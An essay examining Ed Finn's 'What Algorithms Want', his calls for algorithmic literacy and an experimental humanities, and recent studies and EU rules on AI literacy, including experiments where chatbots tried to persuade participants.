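# Ed Finn's call for algorithmic literacy and an experimental humanities of computation

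## Finn's picture of algorithms as systems of code, people and culture

Ed Finn is a literary scholar at Arizona State University and has been the first director of its Center for Science and the Imagination since 2012. He worked as a journalist at Time, Slate and Popular Science before taking a doctorate in English at Stanford, and his CV also lists an undergraduate certificate in applications of computing. In 2017 MIT Press published his book *What Algorithms Want*, a study of the software that recommends films, answers questions, prices taxi rides and trades shares. Finn thinks most people misread this software because they take it for pure mathematics. As remedies, he proposes algorithmic literacy, a basic ability to read how algorithms interact with human culture, and an "experimental humanities", in which scholars work with computation directly as well as comment on it.

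### The book and the essays around it

*What Algorithms Want* consists of an introduction, five chapters and a coda, and Finn sets out his program mostly at the beginning and end. According to his chapter abstracts, he calls for a method of "algorithmic reading" in the introduction and outlines it at the end of chapter 1. The next four chapters are case studies: Apple's Siri and Google's search; Netflix; games and piecework; and Bitcoin. In the coda, "The Algorithmic Imagination", he calls for the experimental humanities.

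Finn first tried out many of these ideas in public. Slate's *The Tyranny of Algorithms* (2015) announced a Washington discussion on 10 December 2015 and listed Finn as a participant, along with the media scholar Ian Bogost, whose work is important to the book. Slate published Finn's essay "Algorithms Aren't Like Spock" on 26 February 2016, and he wrote about Facebook's trending stories for CNN that May. New America, a think tank in Washington, hosted a public conversation about the book on 28 March 2017. The next morning Finn launched a companion essay, *Algorithm of the Enlightenment*, in Issues in Science and Technology. The magazine Aeon published his "Art by Algorithm" that September.

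### What it means to compute something

In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Finn defines an algorithm in two ways. In practical terms, it is a method for solving a problem, such as a recipe. Technically, it is a set of instructions that reaches a result in a finite amount of time. The second definition is mathematical and rests on the idea of effective computability. A problem is effectively computable if some finite step-by-step procedure reliably solves it.

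Alonzo Church and Alan Turing made that idea precise in the 1930s and proved that some well-defined problems have no such procedure. No program, for instance, can always determine correctly whether another program will eventually stop. Finn told New Humanist that these results dismayed mathematicians because the computable region looked so small beside the rest of mathematics. Since then, he said, people have kept expanding that region to include more of cultural life, such as driving.

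"Expanding" is a loose word here. People have restated more and more human activities as problems in the class that Church and Turing marked out, but the class itself has not grown. For example, "What would this person enjoy tonight?" is not a mathematical question, but a company can replace it with "What rating will this account give this title?" and compute an answer. No theorem guarantees that the replacement is fair. Finn has this restating in mind when he uses "effective computability" in a second sense, to mean an ambition. *Algorithms Are Redrawing the Space for Cultural Imagination*, an excerpt adapted from the book, describes a desire within the concept "to make everything computable".

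He finds two claims behind the ambition. The soft claim is that algorithms make useful models of parts of the world. Engineers who hold it want to know which books customers in Spokane will order today. Finn calls them "agnostic about the universe as a system", as quoted in Richard Marshall's review of *What Algorithms Want*. The hard claim is that the world itself is computation. Finn takes it from Stephen Wolfram, the scientist and software entrepreneur who wrote *A New Kind of Science*. Wolfram reasons that the rules of any system correspond to a program, so whatever the system does corresponds to a computation. On this view, a brain, a storm and a working computer are all mathematically equivalent computations. In Finn's account, it follows that all of them should eventually yield to enough ingenuity and grant funding.

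The soft claim does not imply the hard one. A weather model that divides the sky into one-kilometre cubes can produce a good forecast whether or not the atmosphere computes anything, and Finn uses those cubes to show the difference between a model and the weather. He is less careful about Wolfram. *A New Kind of Science* also argues that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no faster way to find out what they will do than to run every step. A universe made of computation might therefore be unpredictable. Finn compares computationalism to Isaac Asimov's Foundation novels, in which mathematicians forecast human history, but this fits the hopes of Silicon Valley better than it fits Wolfram.

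Reviewers disagree about how the pragmatic and computationalist claims about algorithms relate. Gimse, reviewing *What Algorithms Want* (2017), describes a shift over time from the pragmatic understanding to the computationalist one. Marshall describes the two as intertwined and present at the same time. Marshall's account explains more, because a company can build a product on the pragmatic claim while its customers believe the computationalist one.

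### The culture machine

Finn counters both claims with a broader definition of algorithmic systems. He calls them "culture machines" and defines them as "complex assemblages of abstractions, processes, and people", a phrase that Kara (2017), in *Culture on Alien Shores*, quotes from the book's second page. Under this definition, Facebook's news feed includes the code that ranks posts, the employees who tune it, the publishers who, Finn observes, write first for the ranking and only second for readers, and the readers whose clicks become material for the next ranking. In a passage from page 34, reproduced on the blog inkdroid, Finn adds that such a machine produces particular cultural objects and experiences and also shapes culture across a whole society.

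This is why Finn studies a system as it changes rather than a piece of code. Scott Selisker, reviewing the book in the Los Angeles Review of Books, uses Finn's phrase "a system of iterations" to describe the proper object of study, as opposed to what appears at the top of someone's Facebook feed on a given day. For example, when Netflix rented discs by post, it predicted taste from star ratings and offered a million dollars to anyone who could improve the predictions. A team won, but Kara recounts that Netflix never put the winning algorithm into service. A scholar who read all of the winning code would therefore have been studying something Netflix did not use. By then the company was moving to streaming, which gave it records of what people actually watched, and it later hired human taggers to help sort its catalogue into 76,897 micro-genres.

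Kara notes that code is hard for a humanist to study because it runs out of sight and programmers write it for machines to execute. Finn, in Kara's account, "sidesteps" this difficulty by redefining the object of study. But if a culture machine includes policies, assumptions and physical hardware, it is hard to say what lies outside it. And someone who wants to know which rule led to the rejection of her loan application will still have to look at the rules.

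Finn's most popular version of the argument uses two characters from *Star Trek*: Spock, the science officer who prizes logic above everything, and James Kirk, the captain who relies on judgement and breaks rules when he must. *Algorithms are like Kirk, not Spock* opens with technologists presenting a new system for trading stocks or driving cars. The system seems to come from a realm of "Spock-like rationality", because mathematics is supposedly perfect and algorithms consist of mathematics. Selisker completes the comparison in the Los Angeles Review of Books. A working program contains many human assumptions, along with the exceptions, tweaks and decisions that people have added along the way, so it resembles Kirk's log of difficult decisions more than a rulebook Spock might quote.

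Finn's picture is persuasive about how people write software. It is less persuasive about how software runs, because a computer applies the hundredth exception as rigidly as the first rule. It also fits hand-tuned systems better than machine learning. Finn explains in Issues in Science and Technology that machine learning engineers supply inputs and samples of the desired output, and leave the middle as a black box whose workings they do not understand. People still choose the examples and decide what counts as a correct answer, but nobody enters the exceptions one by one, and there is no log of them to read.

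### Four stars and the implementation gap

Finn's term "abstraction" helps explain where human decisions come in. An abstraction is a simplified representation that makes something computable by leaving out part of its context. Computers are stacks of abstractions: binary digits stand for voltages, programming languages stand for binary digits, and the buttons on a screen stand for code. Users don't need to know about the voltages, but leaving out context causes problems when the thing represented is friendship, trust or taste.

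In ASU News' *What do algorithms really want?* (2017), Finn points out that two people who each give a film four stars out of five on Netflix may mean completely different things by it. Suppose one admired the photography but found the story dull, while the other was a parent who was glad the film kept the children quiet. The system stores the same rating for both. If it identifies people with similar taste by comparing their ratings, this match makes it more likely to recommend to the parent whatever the other viewer watches next.

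No procedure can recover a viewer's reason for a rating from those two numbers, because many different reasons lead to the same rating. Netflix got some of the other information it needed from streaming, which records when people watch, how long they watch and where they stop. This information helps, but it is another abstraction with its own omissions, since a viewer who stops after twenty minutes may be bored or may have fallen asleep.

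Finn uses the term "implementation gap" for the distance between the assumptions in a model like this and what happens when it runs in the world. He considers it the most important thing to know about algorithmic systems and "the thing we most frequently misunderstand". As part of his explanation, he points to the seventeenth-century philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who dreamed of a mathematical language in which every grammatical sentence would also be true. Finn told ASU News that people want to believe computers have brought the perfection of that ideal world into this one. As a result, they read depth into errors. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue made a strange move late in its first game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Finn retells the statistician Nate Silver's account, in which the move was a bug, but Kasparov took it as a sign of unsettling intelligence and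 played the next game badly.

People also hide the gap by closing it themselves. They change how they speak so that a phone will understand them, and Finn says he has watched parents repeat sentences to their smartphones with more patience than they show their children. When the phone gets it right, they credit the software. Over time, the model fits its users better partly because they have changed to suit it. As Finn writes, "Implementation runs both ways" (p. 49, quoted in Reader, 2020, *Review of 'What Algorithms Want'*). This makes the gap hard to measure. If someone likes a recommendation, the system may have captured her taste, or years of recommendations may have formed it.

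Finn's examples show that the misunderstanding exists and can do harm. They cannot show that it is the most common one about algorithms, and the engineers who patch such systems every day presumably don't share it.

### Bogost's cathedral

Finn draws heavily on Bogost to explain why the rest of us miss it. Bogost taught media studies and computing at Georgia Tech and published *The Cathedral of Computation* in The Atlantic in January 2015. He suggests replacing the word "algorithms" with "God" whenever someone uses it, to see whether the meaning changes. "Algorithms rule the world" means much the same after the substitution. Bogost concludes that "algorithmic culture" is less a material fact than a devotional one, and that people have let computers replace gods in their minds while insisting that science has freed them from religion.

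Bogost also argues that each generation mistakes its newest metaphor for the final truth. People with mechanical clocks thought their brains ran like clockwork, just as people with software think their brains run like computers. He says "algorithm" has become slang for mistaking a complicated system with many parts for a single simple one. His example is Google Maps, which involves satellites, cars with cameras on their roofs and people driving them, privacy laws and data networks. Bogost does not deny that algorithms have effects, but he calls them caricatures that keep some of a system's logic and discard the rest, and writes that they need other machines and materials to do anything.

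The substitution exercise is weaker than it looks because it tests how headlines and lecture titles sound. A person may repeat "algorithms rule the world" and still ignore every film Netflix suggests. The point about Google Maps doesn't depend on theology, and it is the part Finn relies on most. His introduction borrows the phrase "cathedral of computation" to describe the mixture of reason and belief in people's dealings with software. Much as Bogost does, it treats algorithms as sprawling arrangements of labour, material resources and ideological choices. Finn likes the comparison because so much of what matters in a cathedral is invisible. He repeated to New Humanist a joke from a 1980s computer conference, that with software as with cathedrals, first we build them and then we pray. He also recognises that the image fails in one respect, since a finished cathedral stays more or less as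 it is, whereas Netflix adjusts its pages to each viewer while the viewer is using them.

Bogost and Finn disagree about how to use the word "algorithm". After listing everything inside Google Maps, Bogost calls it "just, well, culture" rather than algorithmic culture, and treats the algorithm as one component among many. Finn keeps the algorithm at the centre and broadens the term to include the other components. This gives him a subject for a book but risks encouraging the habit Bogost complains about. Finn calls the history of the algorithm a love affair, and his title attributes wants to algorithms. When New Humanist asked whether algorithms have intentions, he said that they mostly do not, but that a DeepMind program learning to play Atari games had given him a glimpse of one.

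Finn returns to religious language in the coda, where he sets out three ways of living with culture machines. He writes in its abstract that people can become their "true collaborators", or else their worshippers "or, worse, their pets". The worshippers are the congregation in Bogost's cathedral. A remark Finn made to New Humanist suggests what he means by pets. An alien visiting Earth today, he said, would probably decide that smartphones were the masters, since they tell people where to go and what to think about. Finn hopes for collaboration and thinks it has begun, with software that drafts replies to emails and AlphaGo, a Go program that gives grandmasters some of their most interesting games. All three terms describe a person's relationship with a machine, but Finn's own definition of the machine includes the company that runs it, so anyone who collaborates with Google's search engine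 is also collaborating with Google.

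## Algorithmic literacy: what Finn thinks citizens and scientists need to know

Finn's argument for algorithmic literacy starts from the idea that people can collaborate with a company on fair terms only if they know what the terms are. When New Humanist asked him whether it matters that many people know little about algorithms, he said it does, because algorithms "understand more about us every day". He wants people to know enough to give what his research colleagues call informed consent. In his view, someone who has no basic idea what Facebook or Google does with her information is really a product that the company markets to others, rather than a user of the service. Finn makes a separate argument for scientists, who increasingly get answers they cannot explain from computers.

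### Informed consent

Spelled out, the citizen's argument has four steps:

1. Platforms collect information about people and use it to influence what they see and do.
2. This is fair only if people have agreed to it in something like the way a patient agrees to treatment.
3. Nobody can agree in that way without a basic understanding of the arrangement.
4. So people need a basic ability to read algorithmic systems.

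"Understand" is too strong a word for what platforms do. Netflix could store a viewer's four-star rating without recording why she gave it. But Finn's claim holds without the word, because a system can affect someone even when it is wrong about her. In Issues in Science and Technology, he mentions the models that assess people's creditworthiness and job prospects. A mistaken score can keep an applicant from getting a loan just as an accurate one can, and it gives her more reason to ask how the lender arrived at it.

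The appeal to consent is harder to defend. In medicine, consent has to be voluntary as well as informed, so the patient must be able to refuse. Finn compares the bargains people make with software to "click-wrap" agreements, the contracts that users accept by clicking a button. The comparison weakens his case, because a person who reads every clause can still only accept or refuse, just like a person who reads none. If the only employer in town recruits through one platform, she can't really refuse. Finn could reply that understanding is necessary for consent even where it isn't sufficient, and that people who know what a system could have offered them can press for it. He told New Humanist that the trick is to know which choices the menu leaves out. This is a good reply, but it makes literacy useful mainly for politics, since it gives the person who clicks "I agree" today no more freedom.

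Finn also gives reasons to doubt that people could understand enough. In the same interview he says that the growing archives of data are becoming "increasingly illegible to humans". Algorithms assess billions of data points across thousands of dimensions, while human minds, for the most part, can handle fewer than ten. People can follow the process only through analogies and simplifications, which lose the nuances. Medical consent offers a partial model, because patients consent to operations they couldn't follow, provided they know the purpose, the main risks and the alternatives. A user could likewise know that a platform estimates her income and lets advertisers act on the estimate, without being able to reproduce the calculation. But while a patient consents to one operation, a platform's user agrees to whatever the company later learns to infer from her data, which even the company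 may not know yet.

A doctor also has to explain the treatment, and a patient who doesn't understand it has done nothing wrong. Finn's version expects users to study the systems themselves. A company could then point to the courses on offer and blame its users for not taking them. Finn does not intend this. In his essay in Issues in Science and Technology, he demands ways of looking inside systems as well as literacy, and a right to inspect is of little use to people who don't know what to look for. But literacy costs companies much less than disclosure does, so literacy without disclosure is more likely than the reverse.

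Selisker's review in the Los Angeles Review of Books ties literacy to taking part in public life, a purpose that doesn't depend on consent. He finds the book's broadest conclusion in a passage about crowdfunding, which lets individuals raise money and attention in a period when billionaires have outsized political influence. Successful campaigns have a strong introductory video, frequent updates, tiers of rewards and a good grasp of social media. Selisker calls these "new and possibly unfamiliar skills for a new public sphere", one that can favour "the savvy troll over the clueless expert". He places Finn among those who call for digital media literacy in and outside schools.

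This is a better reason to train scientists and journalists than informed consent is, but the benefit is partly competitive. Space at the top of a feed is limited, and experts who learn to make good videos will compete for it with trolls who, like the one in Selisker's example, already have this kind of literacy.

### The equation nobody could interpret

Finn opens "Algorithm of the Enlightenment" with a machine learning program at Cornell University. By his account, two researchers used it in 2010 to look for patterns in the motion of a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. It moves so erratically that the data look random. Within minutes the program had built its own version of Newton's second law, which relates an object's acceleration to the force acting on it. A biologist then asked the researchers to analyse his data on a complex system of single-celled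 organisms. The program produced a law that fitted the data and predicted what the cells would do next. Nobody understood what the equation meant, though everyone agreed that it worked.

Steven Strogatz, an applied mathematician at Cornell, has called this the "end of insight", a time when machines give answers that people can check but not fully understand. The biologist could check his equation by comparing its predictions with new observations. Such checks are very useful, but without knowing why the equation held, he couldn't tell whether it would still hold at a different temperature or for another species. Finn concedes that people already accept advice they don't understand from doctors and lawyers. The difference, he says, is that a client can pester an expert for reasons and learn something from how the expert delivers the judgement.

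The Cornell story supports the case for algorithmic literacy less than it first appears to. The biologist could read the equation the program had produced, but he lacked a theory of the cells that would have told him what its terms stood for, and no course on algorithms could have supplied one. Physicists recognised the pendulum's law only because Newton had found it first. Neural networks are even harder to interpret, because training produces a mass of numerical connections rather than a formula. Finn notes that these connections offer little insight even to researchers, who presumably already have the literacy he calls for.

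His example from brain imaging supports him better. In 2016 a team from Sweden and the United Kingdom found bugs and statistical errors in three leading programs for analysing brain scans, which put a large body of published research in doubt. Finn blames scientists' habit of using complex software without fully understanding it. More knowledge could have helped here, because a researcher who knew what the software assumed about her data would have had a reason to test the assumption before publishing. Literacy therefore helps scientists avoid misusing their instruments, though it won't bring back the insight that Strogatz misses.

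### Finn's advice and the language model

Finn's practical advice is modest. He told ASU News that one basic form of literacy is to reflect on the choices missing from the menus and interfaces that companies present. He also recommended a primer on symbolic logic, because code works by switching gates on and off, and true-or-false logic doesn't allow for "maybe". He suggested learning about hardware too, including the networks and data centres behind the internet, which people tend to imagine as "some kind of spiritual presence". In Issues in Science and Technology, he also recommends questioning metaphors, especially flattering and simple ones. He recalls the Cold War officers who saw enemy missiles on a screen and had to work out that the cause was something else, perhaps a flock of birds or a software glitch.

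Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, came into general use several years after Finn gave this advice. The lesson in logic explains them poorly. The chips do work in true and false, but the program running on them calculates a probability for each word or fragment of a word that might come next. Knowing how the chips work doesn't help anyone see why a chatbot invents a court case, because that behaviour comes from numbers that training has adjusted to fit enormous amounts of text. Dzioba (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a workshop for teachers, offered a more useful starting point, the contrast between rules that people write and rules that a computer works out from examples.

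People who study data centres can learn who owns a chatbot and what it costs to run, but not why it gave a particular answer. The advice about menus has become more important because a chatbot usually gives one fluent reply without listing alternatives. Questioning metaphors is also useful with a product that companies sell as an "assistant".

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested an online tutorial in which people play the part of a language model through three stages of its training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers, and then choose whichever of two acceptable replies earns the higher reward. The researchers assigned 274 American adults either to the tutorial or to a video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked with a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money for no stated cause, or recommended hotels. The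 odds of persuasion were 42% lower in the tutorial group, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval: 4% to 65% lower). The tutorial also included examples of manipulation, so knowledge of the training stages may not explain the whole effect.

### What literacy changes

Across seven studies, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people who knew more about AI generally wanted to use it less. In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test and then rated how far they would let a chatbot write four assignments for them, from not at all (1) to submitting its text unchanged (5). Each additional correct answer went with a rating 0.05 points lower, or about half a point for ten. Of 301 people the researchers asked online, 64% expected those who know more about AI to want to use it more. All 36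 executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about the technology.

Tully and colleagues give an explanation close to Finn's complaint about the "magic show of algorithmic omniscience". People who knew less about AI were more likely to see it as magical and feel awe at it, which accounted for their greater enthusiasm. In a study of 1,006 people, those with lower literacy were keener on AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as a sense of humour, while those with higher literacy were keener on it for other tasks. The people who knew more also rated AI as more capable and feared it less, so knowledge had not simply made them sceptical.

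This finding is awkward for the argument about consent, because the people readiest to accept the technology are often those who understand it least. But Tully and colleagues measured literacy and did not teach it, so their results can't show that a course would change anyone's behaviour. Experiments are needed to test that, and so far their results conflict.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned high school seniors to a control group or to a group that read a text on how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and reading the text did not reduce that rate. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the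 paper, reading the text made students ignore correct advice more often.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, got a much better result with a four-sentence warning. It told some participants that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can prompt them to persuade. Everyone then discussed a political topic with a chatbot instructed to change their mind. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the shift in attitudes by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Also telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no significant further difference, and the warning did not significantly lower trust in generative AI. The absolute effect was small, about two points on a 100-point scale, because the chatbots did not shift attitudes much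 even without the warning.

These results probably differ because the tasks were different. Every chatbot in Orchinik and Rand's experiments was set up to persuade, so general suspicion was the right response. In the maths puzzles half the advice was good, so a student who became more suspicious of all of it would reject more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau found something similar when they gave people increasingly unreliable AI advice on classifying geometric shapes. Calls for scepticism tended to make performance worse, according to TRR 318, the research centre behind the study.

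Telling good output from bad seems to take practice. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop in which they wrote prompts, judged the replies and revised the prompts. Two days later, the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot and a suggested prompt for each. Half of the suggested prompts lacked important information. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, against 66.7% in the control group, but used the good prompts about as often as the control group did. When they accepted a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, against 27.9% in the control group. The study covered only 116 pupils, and the groups may have differed from the start because the researchers had to assign whole classes by timetable. The two-day gap is also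 too short to show whether the pupils would remember the lesson in the long term.

Knowledge of AI can also bring overconfidence. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes two experiments with some 500 participants. People performed better with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done, and the AI-literate overestimated more than novices did. In HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a researcher named Welsch suggested that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with these systems, a concern that would also apply to Finn's primer on logic.

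### Literacy in law and in schools

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and its Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since 2 February 2025. SpringLex's *Article 4 AI literacy* reproduces the original wording, which required companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with encouragement, as Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* describes.

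Legislators compromised in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, which keeps a binding duty but weakens it. Suppliers and users of AI systems must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff" and of others who operate the systems for them. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy. The legislators said that a strict duty would not suit every organisation and would burden smaller firms in particular. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

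This arrangement avoids one objection to Finn because it places the burden on organisations, but it covers the wrong people for his purposes. A bank that uses AI to assess loans must support the training of its loan officers, taking into account the applicants on whom they will use the system, but it does not have to train the applicants.

Future applicants might learn some algorithmic literacy at school. The OECD and the European Commission released a draft AI literacy framework for primary and secondary education in May 2025, received comments from more than 2,000 people in over 100 countries, and launched the final version on 18 June 2026. The Commission's announcement, which PubAffairs Bruxelles reprinted as *Commission presents AI Literacy Framework with the OECD*, lists four domains: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. In the Commission's account of the draft,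 one domain was still "design AI". "Shape" is closer to Finn's view, because people who will never design a model can still have a say in how their school or town uses one.

The framework is a shared, non-binding reference for teachers and policymakers. It may gain influence through testing, since it also contributes to the 2029 round of PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds. That round will assess "Media & AI Literacy" for the first time, according to KI-Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026). Much will depend on how examiners measure this literacy. In the French study, pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and their own thinking did not reliably predict how they handled the chatbot, so a test that only asks students about their habits could miss what Clerc and colleagues managed to teach.

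## Algorithmic reading and the experimental humanities

Finn wants citizens to know enough to question an algorithmic system, but he expects scholars to interpret one in detail, using a method he calls algorithmic reading. Its aim, which Kara quotes from the book, is "to make all facets of computation legible to human beings". This is ambitious, since Finn also told New Humanist that archives of data are becoming illegible to humans. The aim makes sense only if a system can be legible, in the way a difficult novel is, without anyone following every step.

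By Kara's account, the method covers four aspects of a system. Put as questions, they are:

- Process: how does the system choose, whatever it happens to choose today?
- Abstraction: what did its designers simplify or leave out to make the problem computable?
- Implementation: what labour, equipment and repairs keep it running, and where does it fail?
- Imagination: what does it make thinkable, and what does it produce that nobody expected?

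### Reading Netflix

Finn's chapter on Netflix has material for all four questions. The process changed when the company moved from star ratings to viewing records and then added human taggers. In his chapter abstract, Finn describes this as a "rejection of a big-data statistics approach to taste" in favour of a hybrid of people and computers. "Rejection" is too strong because, according to Gimse's review, the taggers worked alongside algorithms that kept tracking subscribers.

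The abstraction lies in the tags, which turn films into combinations of features and leave out whether a film is any good. Kara enjoys one of the resulting micro-genres, violent thrillers about cats for children aged eight to ten. A small vocabulary of tags can produce a total as large as 76,897 without an enormous study of taste. For example, 20 moods, 20 genres, 20 subjects and 10 audiences would give 80,000 combinations. Finn's abstract says the scheme covers "all real and potential films", so a category can exist before anyone has made a film that fits it.

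In discussing implementation, Kara compares Netflix's taggers with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks that software handles badly. Amazon calls this "artificial artificial intelligence", and Netflix's taggers also do by hand work that subscribers may think a machine does. Implementation had a large physical side too, and Marshall's review repeats Finn's figure that Netflix accounted for roughly a third of all internet data downloaded at peak times in 2014.

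Finn's evidence on the question about imagination includes the category system's "inexplicable fondness for Perry Mason", the television defence lawyer, which he describes in Issues in Science and Technology. The system's chief architect couldn't explain it and spoke of "ghosts in the machine", which people sometimes call a bug and sometimes a feature. The result and the architect's puzzlement are on record, but their meaning is open to interpretation, and Finn offers two readings. In the book, according to Kara, he treats glitches as one place to glimpse an alien intelligence. In the essay, he compares Perry Mason to 42, the answer to life, the universe and everything in Douglas Adams's novel, as a precise but meaningless reply to an incoherent question.

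A more mundane explanation may be that a long run of similar stories about one lawyer would collect nearly identical tags, which alone could crowd the categories. Someone with access to the tags could check this by counting them, which would be sensible before attributing imagination to the system.

*House of Cards*, the political drama Netflix commissioned with David Fincher as director and Kevin Spacey as star, is the harder case. Netflix committed to two seasons in advance, partly because its data suggested that this combination would be popular. The company's Ted Sarandos described such decisions as 70 percent data and 30 percent human judgment. Kara's review gives only the 70 percent, but Marshall also quotes Sarandos saying that the thirty "needs to be on top". In the full remark, Sarandos is describing people who consulted the data and then made up their minds.

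Finn goes well beyond the commissioning, arguing that an "aesthetic of abstraction" permeates the show "from inception to delivery", including what appears on screen. Kara objects that there is little evidence that Fincher and his team worked this way. This is a good objection, because a drama about calculating politicians will probably look calculating however its producers chose the cast. To support his claim, Finn would need scripts, notes or interviews showing that the makers used Netflix's data, or a comparison with similar dramas from ordinary broadcasters.

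The show's popularity doesn't settle the matter either. In a passage Marshall quotes, Finn says Netflix was confident that "it could make fans for this show" by tailoring the pages on which subscribers choose what to watch. If so, the viewing figures are as hard to interpret as a viewer's liking for a recommendation, since Netflix may have created the demand it predicted. This is the best result of Finn's reading, and he reaches it by asking how the system works once people are using it.

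Kara finds Finn's discussion of the method "somewhat short" and says the book can feel "unfocused and disorienting", though Kara partly expects this of an exploratory book for general readers. The shortness matters more, because readers can use the four aspects to decide what to examine but not to distinguish a correct reading from one that is merely clever.

### What makes the humanities experimental

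Experiments could help test such readings. Finn, as quoted by Marshall, defines the experimental humanities as "a set of strategies for direct engagement with algorithmic production and scholarship". This approach draws on theories of improvisation and experimental investigation. Finn says a culture of process requires "a processual criticism that is both reflexive and playful".

Critics can argue about page 90 of a novel because every reader has the same words, but a critic who describes her own Netflix page describes only one output of a changing system. To learn how the system behaves, she could open several accounts, give each different viewing habits and compare what Netflix recommends on each. This would be an experiment, and a playful one if she tried things without knowing what she was looking for.

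A "reflexive" critic also examines her own position. In his Aeon essay "Art by Algorithm", Finn asks how anyone could separate a book critic from the "highly personalised algorithms" that manage her notes, communications and browsing history. The blog The Teeming Brain reprints the passage.

This differs from the better-known practice of using computers to analyse literature. In their *Introduction* to a special issue of Digital Humanities Quarterly, Marino and Douglass (2023) recall Kathleen Fitzpatrick's distinction between scholars who use digital technologies to study traditional objects and those who use humanities methods to study digital ones. Finn started in the first group; his CV lists early work mapping the digital networks around Toni Morrison's novels. The experimental humanities belongs mainly with the second group, but its practitioners also operate or build what they study.

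Finn's approach is closest to critical code studies, which Marino and Douglass define as interpreting the "extra-functional significance" of source code, or the cultural significance that grows out of what the code does. Since 2010, the field's working groups have read the code of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, and of the Apollo moon lander. These scholars can point to the line of code that supports their interpretation. Finn's approach is less precise, but it works when a company keeps its code secret.

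Language models have made the boundary less clear, because people can learn little from the code about why a model produces a given sentence. In the same special issue, Minh Hua and Rita Raley mapped the workings of OpenAI's GPT-2 and then checked their map against two applications that ran on it, including the text adventure game AI Dungeon.

### Cow Clicker

Finn's fourth chapter begins with Cow Clicker, a working game that Bogost built to mock Facebook games such as FarmVille. Players could click on a picture of a cow once every six hours to earn a point, or pay to click sooner. They could also invite up to eight friends to their "pasture", where a click by any of them earned everyone a point. Each click posted an announcement to the player's Facebook feed. About 50,000 people joined. According to Marshall, Bogost spoke of "revulsion and self-loathing" at what he had made. Gimse says the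 parody had become a version of what it set out to criticise.

Darren Wershler, a poet and media scholar whom Finn quotes, thinks such systems already have a place for their critics. His example is Mechanical Turk, Amazon's service for hiring online workers, which is named after a chess-playing "automaton" that concealed a human player. Artists have used the service to make works about badly paid digital labour. Wershler calls the Turk "a mechanism that already includes a spot for you". That spot may belong to the player, the hidden operator, the spectator or the critic who explains the trick. It may also belong to the artist who misuses the machine, since a poet who hires workers on Mechanical Turk to expose their conditions is still one of its customers.

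Wershler's point defeats the idea that a critic can experiment on these systems from outside. Finn partly concedes this by asking for reflexive criticism. A defender of Finn can add that a failure like Bogost's is itself a finding. FarmVille had crops and scenery, so a critic studying only FarmVille couldn't tell whether people played for those or for the points and the friends. People still played when Bogost removed nearly everything except the points and the friends.

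The finding is rough, because the figure of 50,000 doesn't distinguish people who were hooked from people who were enjoying the joke, and Bogost had no version without friends or scores for comparison. The defence also works only when the experimenter expected something definite, since otherwise any outcome can pass for an insight. Bogost did have a definite expectation, as he meant the game to make people see how empty the genre was. Calling the result a finding still doesn't help Wershler's underpaid workers.

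In *Code against code*, Edmond and Bednarz (2024) wrote programs to try to reconstruct the procedure behind *Irritant*, a partly computer-generated novel by Darby Larson. Larson had described replacing 70 words one by one, with a change every 4,000 words. Edmond and Bednarz counted 272,267 words and set aside the first 8,000 as starting material, which left room for about 66 changes. They never recovered the full procedure, but they say the attempt revealed "more thematic depth" in the novel.

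The word count is a more solid result than a reading of *House of Cards*, which readers can't check in the same way. Anyone with the text can repeat the count, and because the code is printed, readers can also find its mistakes. One early count, for example, would find "the" inside "other", though the charts that follow avoid the problem.

### Finn's own experiments

Finn has mostly pursued these ideas through art and science fiction. In "Art by Algorithm", he asks how people will recognise great beauty among "an increasingly perfect average" once every art has its equivalent of Auto-Tune, the software that corrects a singer's pitch. The blog post *Human Creativity and Technology* reproduces the essay's final paragraph, in which Finn says that artists are the people most needed to make sense of such a future. In *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, Finn (2025) recalls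 that he used to see science fiction as a way to start conversations about technology, but that after founding the Center he began to see it as part of a feedback loop with real innovation.

Finn's CV lists a course called "Reading the Algorithm" in autumn 2022 and Imaginarium AI (2018–19), a $150,000 project that used science fiction to explore the challenges and opportunities of AI. The Hewlett Foundation and Google paid for the project, which Wershler might regard as another spot for the critic.

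In 2023 Finn helped run a scientific experiment. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes how he and three MIT researchers had 310 people talk for about half an hour with a chatbot for mental health support. They told each participant, at random, that the chatbot cared about them, had no motives, or would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked to a chatbot built on the language model GPT-3 and the other half to a version of ELIZA.

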